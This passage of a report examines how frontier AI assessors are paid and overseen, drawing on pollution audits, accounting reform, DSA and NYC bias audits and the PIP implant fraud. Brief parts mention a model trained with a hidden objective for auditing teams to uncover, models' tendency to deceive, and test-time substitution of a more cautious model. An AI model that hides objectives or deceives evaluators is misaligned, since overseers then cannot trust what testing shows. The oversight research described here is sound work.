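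The figures are invented, and real assessors also care about their reputations and about getting the answer right. But the incentive can do damage even if every assessor is honest. Some honest firms are more lenient than others, and if developers keep hiring the lenient ones, the strict ones will shrink or close.

The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. An accounting firm with a thousand clients can afford to lose one, but an AI assessor with five clients paying equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

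### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

There is good experimental evidence that auditors respond to such incentives. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire and pay an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

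Yet the plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

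1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

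Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of plants under the old rules. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a very clean result. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, a rate of about 6%.

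Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' work under the two sets of rules and still found more truthful reporting under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

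Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. There is weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. The researchers expect the changes to work best together. For example, higher pay without rechecks would do little to stop a plant from bribing its auditor.

### What carries over to AI

Before Gujarat's successful reform, its rules for auditors already included certification, rotation and the threat of being struck off, yet more than a quarter of audits contained a false pass. All three measures are popular proposals for AI auditing.

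Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from credit ratings. The research compared one agency paid by the companies it rated with another paid by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

The rechecks would be harder to copy. Gujarat had legal limits for pollution and a standard way to measure it, so a large gap between two readings was good evidence that someone had made a mistake or lied. According to the developers' own Frontier Model Forum, frontier AI lacks technical standards for capability evaluations, which makes assessors' results hard to compare. Two honest teams can get different scores because one tried harder to elicit the model's capabilities. If their pay depended on matching each other, both would have a reason to run familiar tests and leave out unusual results that nobody else had found, which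 may be the ones that matter most for systemic risk.

Random assignment also needs enough assessors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while the Forum says few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. If only three could test a model for biological risks, and two already worked for the developer's competitors, choosing one at random would achieve little.

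AI assessments are in one way easier to recheck than pollution audits, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model for another team to test months later, while a plant's emissions can change between the audit and the recheck. Rechecks could begin with questions that need little judgement, such as whether the assessor ran the tests it listed and whether the transcripts support its count of failures.

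An overseer could also plant a fault and check whether assessors find it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. In a 2025 research version, Anthropic trained a hidden objective into a model and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed. An exercise that assessors know about measures only their skill. To measure their honesty as well, the overseer would have to plant the fault in what looked like an ordinary assessment.

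### Separating payment from choice

The simplest reform would have the developer pay for the assessment but let a public body choose the assessor from an approved list and fix the fee in advance. This would cost taxpayers little. But the developer would have to give confidential information to a team it had not vetted, and the team might lack the right expertise. The developer could be allowed to object on grounds of security or a conflict of interest, but if the list were short, it could in effect choose its assessor by objecting to a few of the others.

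Under pooled funding, developers would all pay into one fund, which would hire the assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that an audit at its second assurance level would cost at least roughly $1 million. At that price, auditing fifteen developers would cost $15 million a year. Raising that money would be easier than agreeing on who runs the fund. If the largest contributors controlled its board, they would together regain the influence each had given up. Even a well-run fund might produce assessors who were hard on individual companies but reluctant to criticise the industry as a whole.

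Governments can pay instead, as Britain does for AISI. In *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, NTIA favours more federal support for independent auditing in the United States, including money for research and computing power. It also wants the government to be able to run evaluations as a backstop. A publicly funded assessor does not depend on commercial clients, but it is exposed to budget cuts and political pressure.

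A more modest change is to make the developer pay upfront. In 2008, New York's attorney general and credit-rating agencies agreed to require upfront payment for ratings. A client then can't withhold the fee because it dislikes the result, but it can still go elsewhere next time. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms of engagement to make this switching harder, and calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the developer pay.

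### Rotation, cooling-off periods and disclosure

Rotation limits how long an assessor can work for the same company, so that the two don't become too comfortable. It did not prevent false reporting in Gujarat, perhaps because a new auditor had the same reason as the old one to build a reputation for leniency. Rotation also loses knowledge, since an assessor may need months to understand a developer's logs and training methods, and there may be nobody equally good to take over. A compromise from American accounting rules would suit AI better. The audit firm may stay, but the partner in charge must change every five years.

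A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a developer and an assessor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends one in both directions. The wait shrinks the pool of candidates, which matters because much of the expertise is inside the companies. NTIA quotes a comment from Anthropic that red-teaming talent (people skilled at attacking models to find their weaknesses) "currently resides within private AI labs". A narrower rule would let former staff become assessors at once but keep them from assessing their old employer's models for a year or two.

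Disclosing ties to the developer takes little effort, and every assessor could start now. Disclosure lets readers look for the effects of a conflict of interest, though it doesn't remove the conflict. Each report should at least state who chose the assessor, what money or free computing the developer provided, who could end the contract, and whether the developer removed anything from the text.

### What changed in accounting after Enron

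Enron, an American energy company that had hidden its debts, collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it challenged the accounts.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation supervised by the federal securities regulator. The board registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or ban them. It is funded by compulsory fees, so an audit firm that dislikes an inspection can't cut the board's income.

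The Act left the basic conflict of interest in place. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, although a committee of independent directors must now do the hiring. Three former chairmen of the securities regulator testified in favour of compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress did not adopt it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. In terms of the earlier table, the PCAOB added rechecks but left the choice of auditor with the client.

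PCAOB inspections seem to have improved audits. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of US-listed companies, comparing those in countries that allowed the inspections with those in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment.

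Oversight also reduced the number of auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the reform, and that they tended to be of lower quality than those that stayed. Enough accounting firms remained to do the work, but AI has so few assessors that an overseer might have to phase in its requirements or risk leaving some developers with nobody to assess them.

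An overseer's inspection plans also need protection from the assessors it inspects. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired staff from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then revised the paperwork for some of those audits. In 2019 the US securities regulator fined the firm $50 million for this and for cheating on internal training exams. An assessor of AI systems that knew which of its evaluations an overseer would recheck could likewise revise its records of them.

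*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar non-profit overseer for AI. The overseer could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The paper also recommends several tiers of accreditation and endorsements for particular specialties, which makes sense because an expert in computer security may know nothing about biological viruses. Brundage adds in *The Launch of AVERI* that a private body could attract better staff by paying more than the government does.

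Unlike the PCAOB, which could draw on decades of accounting standards, an AI overseer would have to help write the rules it enforced. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessors that includes AVERI, has published a first standard, AEF-1. Brundage considers it a great start but only an early "bronze standard", and wants something much more detailed. Philanthropists could pay experts to review finished audits and publish the results, without waiting for a law.

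### Who pays AI's assessors now

AI assessors have several kinds of funding, and none of them makes an assessor fully independent.

| Assessor | Main source of money | What it gets from developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Access and free computing credits |
| AVERI | Donations | Offers of free computing credits |
| Irregular | Customers, including frontier developers | Fees and access |
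| Accenture | Consulting clients worldwide | Fees and access from Anthropic |
| AISI | British taxpayers | Access |

AVERI lists no frontier developer among its donors. Its money comes from foundations, companies and individuals, including several current and former employees of frontier developers, but no current executives. According to Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, no donor provides most of its funding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI credits to use their models.

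Computing credits are less of a worry than cash because AVERI can't pay salaries with them. They still have value, since AVERI would otherwise have to buy the computing or do without it. Donors can have interests too. One AVERI donor, the AI Underwriting Company, could gain business if insurers began to demand audits.

Apollo Research also started with charitable grants, and it tests models in cooperation with developers such as OpenAI. A non-profit that depends on donors may lose a grant if its findings disappoint them. This is a milder version of the commercial problem, because the donors don't usually own the model it is testing.

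### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic named the large consulting firm Accenture as the first of these evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture's evaluators will test models and safeguards. Embedded evaluators in general should be able to watch training, follow decisions and talk to staff.

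*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it believes the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist. Accenture is also the largest customer for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a harsh evaluation could damage the two companies' business relationship.

Accenture's financial dependence on Anthropic can be measured for the whole firm or for the unit leading the work. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, the yearly payment would be about 0.3% of its revenue. But the contract is likely to matter far more to Faculty, the specialist AI business within Accenture that will lead the work. A rule on financial dependence should therefore apply to the team doing the assessment as well as to its parent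 company.

In October, Anthropic began giving similar access to METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what it looks for in an evaluator, including expertise in frontier models, no equity in the company, and no financial or operational dependence on it. Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from the company, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

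In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be one, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. As evidence of closeness, Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges suggests that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

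METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* publicly concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim of very low risk in its February 2026 report. So METR's social ties to Anthropic have not stopped it from criticising the company. They could still affect how strongly METR words a criticism or which problems it looks for, and a reader would have trouble detecting either effect.

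Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A week after METR's access began, the law professor Evelyn Aswad also questioned whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight, in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had already said that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it lets evaluators see that information and give the public their conclusions.

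That is a good reason to give evaluators access, but it doesn't justify letting Anthropic choose them or make the final decision on redactions. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, don't need the bank's invitation. Anthropic could make its arrangement more like bank supervision by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and letting an outside arbiter settle disputes over redactions. It could also promise to publish its reasons if it ended the arrangement early.

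### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer can also influence an assessment through its own employees, who know which records exist and what they mean. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. At least one of the dismissals involved contact with METR.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and wrote that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not publicly specify the information involved.

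The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but had given no details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers warned that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

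The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint, since a careless disclosure could expose a customer's data or a security weakness. But even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from speaking to an assessor if they don't know what they are allowed to disclose.

The case also shows how small this field is. When Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, Korbak worked at AISI and Balesni at Apollo Research. A strict cooling-off rule might have delayed their move to OpenAI, but it would also have left the company with fewer people who understood what assessors need.

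Before an assessment starts, developers and assessors could agree in writing what employees may share and whom they should ask when unsure. These rules would protect employees who followed them and give everyone fair warning of what would break them. If the developer wanted to dismiss someone over contact with an assessor, a person outside its management should review the evidence first.

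## What earlier compulsory audits of algorithms achieved

METR and Accenture can examine Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it. A law could stop developers from refusing, but the examination might still be shallow, and the developer might ignore the result. Three older regimes show what can happen when outside checks are compulsory but the company still chooses and pays the assessor. The EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools. The EU's certification of medical devices is much older than both and mostly covers physical products, but it produced the best-known failure of a compulsory check.

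### What the EU requires of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists the systemic risks that Article 34 requires these companies to assess: the spread of illegal content; harm to human rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's well-being. Unlike the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, this one does not depend on how advanced the technology is. Companies must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks.

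Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Article 37 makes the company pay for an independent audit every year, covering these duties and dozens of narrower ones, such as explaining to users why it removed a post. According to the text reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Any opinion other than "positive" must include recommendations, and the company then has a month to adopt them or justify its refusal. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the Act.

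To keep auditors independent, the Act bars them from accepting a fee that depends on the result, selling the company related services in the year before or after the audit, or auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row.

### Two rounds of opinions

Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first audits in late 2024. The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares these first audits with the 23 published by the end of 2025.

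| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions are less damning than they look, because one failure is normally enough to make the whole opinion negative. If a platform had fifty duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each, its chance of a clean record would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%. A platform that sends some letters late can therefore receive the same overall opinion as one that ignores a danger to elections.

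Opinions on individual duties are more informative. In the second round, 43% of platforms got a negative opinion on their duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it. On the duty to identify and assess systemic risks, only 5% got a negative opinion, 32% got a positive one and 45% got a positive one with comments. Auditors reached no conclusion for the other 18%.

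An auditor can take a hundred complaints and count the late replies, but has no comparable way to measure how badly a company has underestimated its effect on public debate. Audit results are therefore not good evidence that platforms assess systemic risks better than they answer complaints.

Audit results for some duties improved between the rounds. The share of opinions that were negative fell from 26% to 5% for explaining restrictions to users, and by about the same amount for manipulative design. Companies probably fixed some of the problems that auditors had pointed out. But the share rose from 15% to 43% for answering people who report illegal content. The second round included four newly audited platforms. KPMG also audits platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work.

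### Vague duties and cautious auditors

The EU's detailed audit rules let each platform set the benchmarks for its own compliance. Auditors may comment on a poor benchmark but may not replace it with their own, according to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*. Deloitte adds that many auditors and platforms had asked for this arrangement. For a duty as broad as assessing a platform's effect on elections, the choice of benchmark largely decides the audit's result.

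Albert read the nineteen first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedures, looking at whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. They would have had to decide for themselves what counts as a "critical impact" before they could say that a particular feature should have had one.

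Auditors were most cautious where the Commission was already investigating. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised its members to give no opinion in many such cases, because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Auditors therefore reached no conclusion on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round. This caution is understandable, since an auditor whose opinion later clashes with the Commission's could face legal trouble, but it means auditors are most likely to withhold judgement on platforms already under suspicion.

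FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), did not follow this advice. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on the systemic-risk duties. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, moderation and advertising affected those risks. X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but could not produce the assessment. X also limits the reach of some borderline posts instead of removing them. X counted this policy only as a safeguard, although leaving the posts up could also add to the risk.

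X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. It then hired BDO, which withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. KPMG's figures for the second round show no negative opinion for X on any individual duty. Changing auditors is legal, and Albert points out that other EU audit rules periodically require it. But an audit puts little pressure on a company that can replace a critical auditor with one whose published policy is to withhold opinions on matters under investigation.

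Keeping a strict auditor doesn't guarantee change either. Pornhub's auditor, also FTI, rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that the checks would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument but has no power to order changes.

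### What the Commission found by testing

The first large fines over systemic risk came from the European Commission's own investigations. In May 2026 the Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment. Temu had relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own site, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products from Temu. A very high percentage of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could choke a child.

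Two months later the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess or reduce the risk of illegal products. AliExpress had judged its moderation by a single indicator that did not properly measure whether illegal products kept appearing, according to PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026). The Commission's tests showed that the site had recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them. AliExpress called the fine "disproportionate" and said it did not reflect the company's improvements, according to Corder's *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (2026).

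The audits seem to have contributed little to either case. AliExpress's first auditor had given no conclusion on systemic risk, and Temu had still not published an audit in December 2025. The Commission's summaries of its evidence mention the companies' risk assessments, their answers to its questions, and its own tests, but no audits. The summaries may be incomplete, so an audit could have helped without being mentioned.

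The written risk assessments were more useful. The law required each company to estimate the size of its risks, so the Commission could compare those estimates with the test results. Companies also publish these assessments, and *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national regulators searched the first set for recurring risks.

Outside researchers are mostly critical of the assessments and the audits. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined the nineteen first-round audits and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' published data about themselves. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress between the first two sets of risk reports in how platforms deal with threats to elections and public debate. Albert found it hard to tell from the audits what methods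 and evidence the auditors had used. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which examined audits of four social media services, proposes algorithmic auditing, in which the auditor simulates users and records what the platform shows them. This would make audits more like the Commission's product tests.

### New York's bias audits

Local Law 144 took effect in New York City in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. As *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) describes, the employer must publish a summary of the audit, notify candidates, and report results by race or ethnicity and by sex. The main measure is the *impact ratio*:

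impact ratio = (group's selection rate) / (highest selection rate of any group).

If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and go on using the tool. But anyone who wanted to sue the employer for discrimination could then use that ratio as evidence, which is a strong reason not to publish.

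The ratio also depends on whose data the auditor uses. Under the city's rules, an employer can sometimes rely on data pooled from several employers. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, a ratio of 0.6, and 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women at the others. The pooled ratio is 0.96, which hides the disparity at the first employer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

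Lucas Wright and colleagues measured compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool. Others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a score that a recruiter weighs equally with other information may not meet that test. Employers decide this themselves and don't have to publish the decision, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

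Nearly all the audits that researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8, but this may partly reflect which employers chose to publish. Suppose 60 of 100 employers use tools with ratios above 0.8 and the other 40 use tools with ratios below it. If half of the first group publish their audits but only one in twenty of the second group do, the public will see 30 audits with ratios above 0.8 and two with ratios below it.

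The city's enforcement did little to correct this. In a December 2025 review, New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the responsible city agency's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the agency had found one, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The agency had particular trouble when an employer did not disclose its use of AI or post an audit, according to a newsletter from the comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them, so they had no reason to complain.

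Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Fines start at $500 and can reach $1,500 for later violations, so a year of violations could cost more than half a million dollars. Critics often blame low fines, but most employers would take fines on that scale seriously if they thought the city was likely to catch them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

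Even full compliance with the law would leave systemic risks in hiring unexamined. The law does not cover age, although Bone and colleagues found that language models excluded older applicants more often. An impact ratio also compares groups only within one set of decisions, so it cannot show whether different employers are rejecting the same people.

### The PIP breast implants

In the EU, the maker of a high-risk medical device must hire a notified body to check its product design or quality system before sale. Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU* recounts how Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, hired the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV approved PIP's quality system, but PIP was secretly filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

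TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested, so PIP only had to hide the industrial silicone on the days of the visits. The French regulator discovered the fraud when it inspected the factory in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures.

Testing a few implants might have exposed PIP much sooner. If half the implants on the market contained the wrong gel, a laboratory that analysed five chosen at random would have had a 97% chance of finding it in at least one. A German woman who sued TÜV argued that delivery notes and invoices would also have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

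Her case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records (Mezher, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, 2017). But a body that had evidence of a possible problem had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations (Jones Day, *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies*, 2019). The ruling helps an assessor that avoids looking for evidence, because it then has less to act on.

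French courts disagreed about TÜV's responsibility for years. A commercial court found TÜV negligent in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that ruling on the grounds that TÜV had no obligation to sample or test the implants, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*. TÜV maintained that PIP had defrauded it too. France's highest civil court reopened the case in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021, eleven years after the regulator's inspection.

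The EU changed its inspection rules much sooner. From 2013 it called for unannounced inspections and checks on samples, and introduced rules on conflicts of interest (CMS, *French PIP/TÜV decision*). It also tightened supervision of the roughly 80 notified bodies. A country could now designate one only after a joint assessment with experts from the Commission and other countries, and then had to monitor it regularly (Medical Xpress, *EU improves safety of implants after PIP scandal*, 2013).

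A 2017 law made the stricter system permanent and required every notified body to qualify again. Only about 20 had done so when the law took full effect in May 2021. There were too few bodies to recertify existing devices in time, so in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to 2027 and 2028 to avoid shortages in hospitals.

### How closely frontier AI resembles these cases

The DSA and Local Law 144 differ most in who decides which companies the law covers. The European Commission publishes a list of the platforms under the DSA's strictest rules, and 23 of the 25 services that owed an audit had published one by December 2025. In New York, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and 18 of 391 published an audit. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since some of those employers did not owe an audit, but the public can tell which companies have failed to publish a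 required audit only in the EU.

Frontier developers are more like platforms in this respect, because they are few and well known, and a regulator can list them by the computing power they use in training. A model that a developer uses only internally is more like a New York hiring tool, because outsiders may not know it exists. The hiring law is a closer guide to rules for the many firms that build products on rented models.

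The DSA audits also suggest that, if audits of frontier developers became compulsory, auditors would probably be good at catching a missing approval or a safety test run after the deadline. They would be much less willing to say that a developer had underestimated the risk of losing control of a model, unless they had a firmer standard than the developer's own.

A developer could swap in a more cautious model for a test, much as PIP hid its industrial silicone from inspectors, and the remedy is similar. Assessors could open ordinary accounts without telling the developer and check whether the public service behaves like the model they tested. Ordinary accounts don't reach internal models, so to check those, assessors would need unannounced access to the developer's own computers.

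Buying samples worked in the Temu case because unsafe chargers were common. Sampling would not catch a danger that appears once in many millions of conversations, so assessors of frontier models would still need to test them with their safeguards off.

The DSA has begun to apply directly to frontier AI. According to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the extra duties. These duties apply to ChatGPT as a service, so they would not cover a model that OpenAI never releases.

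X's chatbot Grok has already raised the question of how well companies assess their own AI. The Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks, including manipulated sexual images, before adding Grok's features to its platform, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. In its 2026 risk assessment, X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that X treated the images mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere.

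## What happens after an adverse finding

An *adverse finding* is one that points to a credible safety hazard. It protects nobody until someone acts on it, and a company may refuse to act, as Pornhub did. If the hazard is in an AI model, the developer can repair or withhold the model, a regulator can order a change, customers can refuse to buy the product, and insurers can refuse to cover it. If the assessor publishes the finding, other people can prepare for the danger.

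### Who can act on a finding

| Who acts | What they can do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Retrain the model, add a safeguard, restrict access or cancel a release | Enough detail to reproduce the problem, and a manager willing to delay a launch |
| Regulator | Order a change or a withdrawal | Legal power over the model, and evidence that would survive an appeal |
| Customer or insurer | Refuse to buy or to insure | The finding itself, and a workable alternative |
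| Everyone else | Repair their computers, keep backups, change how they use AI | Published detail that helps defenders more than attackers, and time to use it |

The developer can usually act fastest, because it controls the model and can often add a filter within days. It has much less control once people have downloaded the model's weights, because they can keep using the old version even after the developer publishes a repaired one.

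A regulator can act on an adverse finding without the developer's agreement. But even a regulator that can restrict or recall a model, such as the EU's AI Office, can do little about a finding if the assessor's contract prohibits sharing the report with regulators.

Most customers are too small to influence a frontier developer, so the most important buyer is often a government. OpenAI's blueprint for an American federal framework includes a "procurement gate", which would tie government purchases to safety requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the gate and the blueprint's other main requirements depend on steps the blueprint leaves out. For example, an agency can't reject a model for failing an audit until someone has decided what counts as failing.

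Systemic risk matters to insurers because many clients could claim at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms for $1 million each, and each firm has a 1% chance of a claim in any year. The insurer would pay about $10 million a year on average, but if all the firms share one model that fails everywhere at once, it has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. It may prefer not to offer cover at all. To decide, it would need to know which firms share a model, and few insurers are likely to have that information.

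Publication is the best route when no single company can remove the danger. If forty employers reject the same applicants, each can truthfully say that it controls only its own hiring, but a published finding might persuade some to change their tools. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists government preparedness as one purpose of evaluation and recommends repeated tests so that governments can adjust as capabilities change. But AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after the launch, too late for anyone to use them to prepare for the release.

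Publishing a finding also puts pressure on the company responsible. In 2010 Ashish Arora and colleagues found that software makers were about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. But a model's tendency to deceive is harder to fix than a coding error, so the effect on AI developers may be weaker.

### How often companies respond

The most direct evidence on AI comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center by Stephen Casper and three colleagues. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and sorted the findings.

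| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
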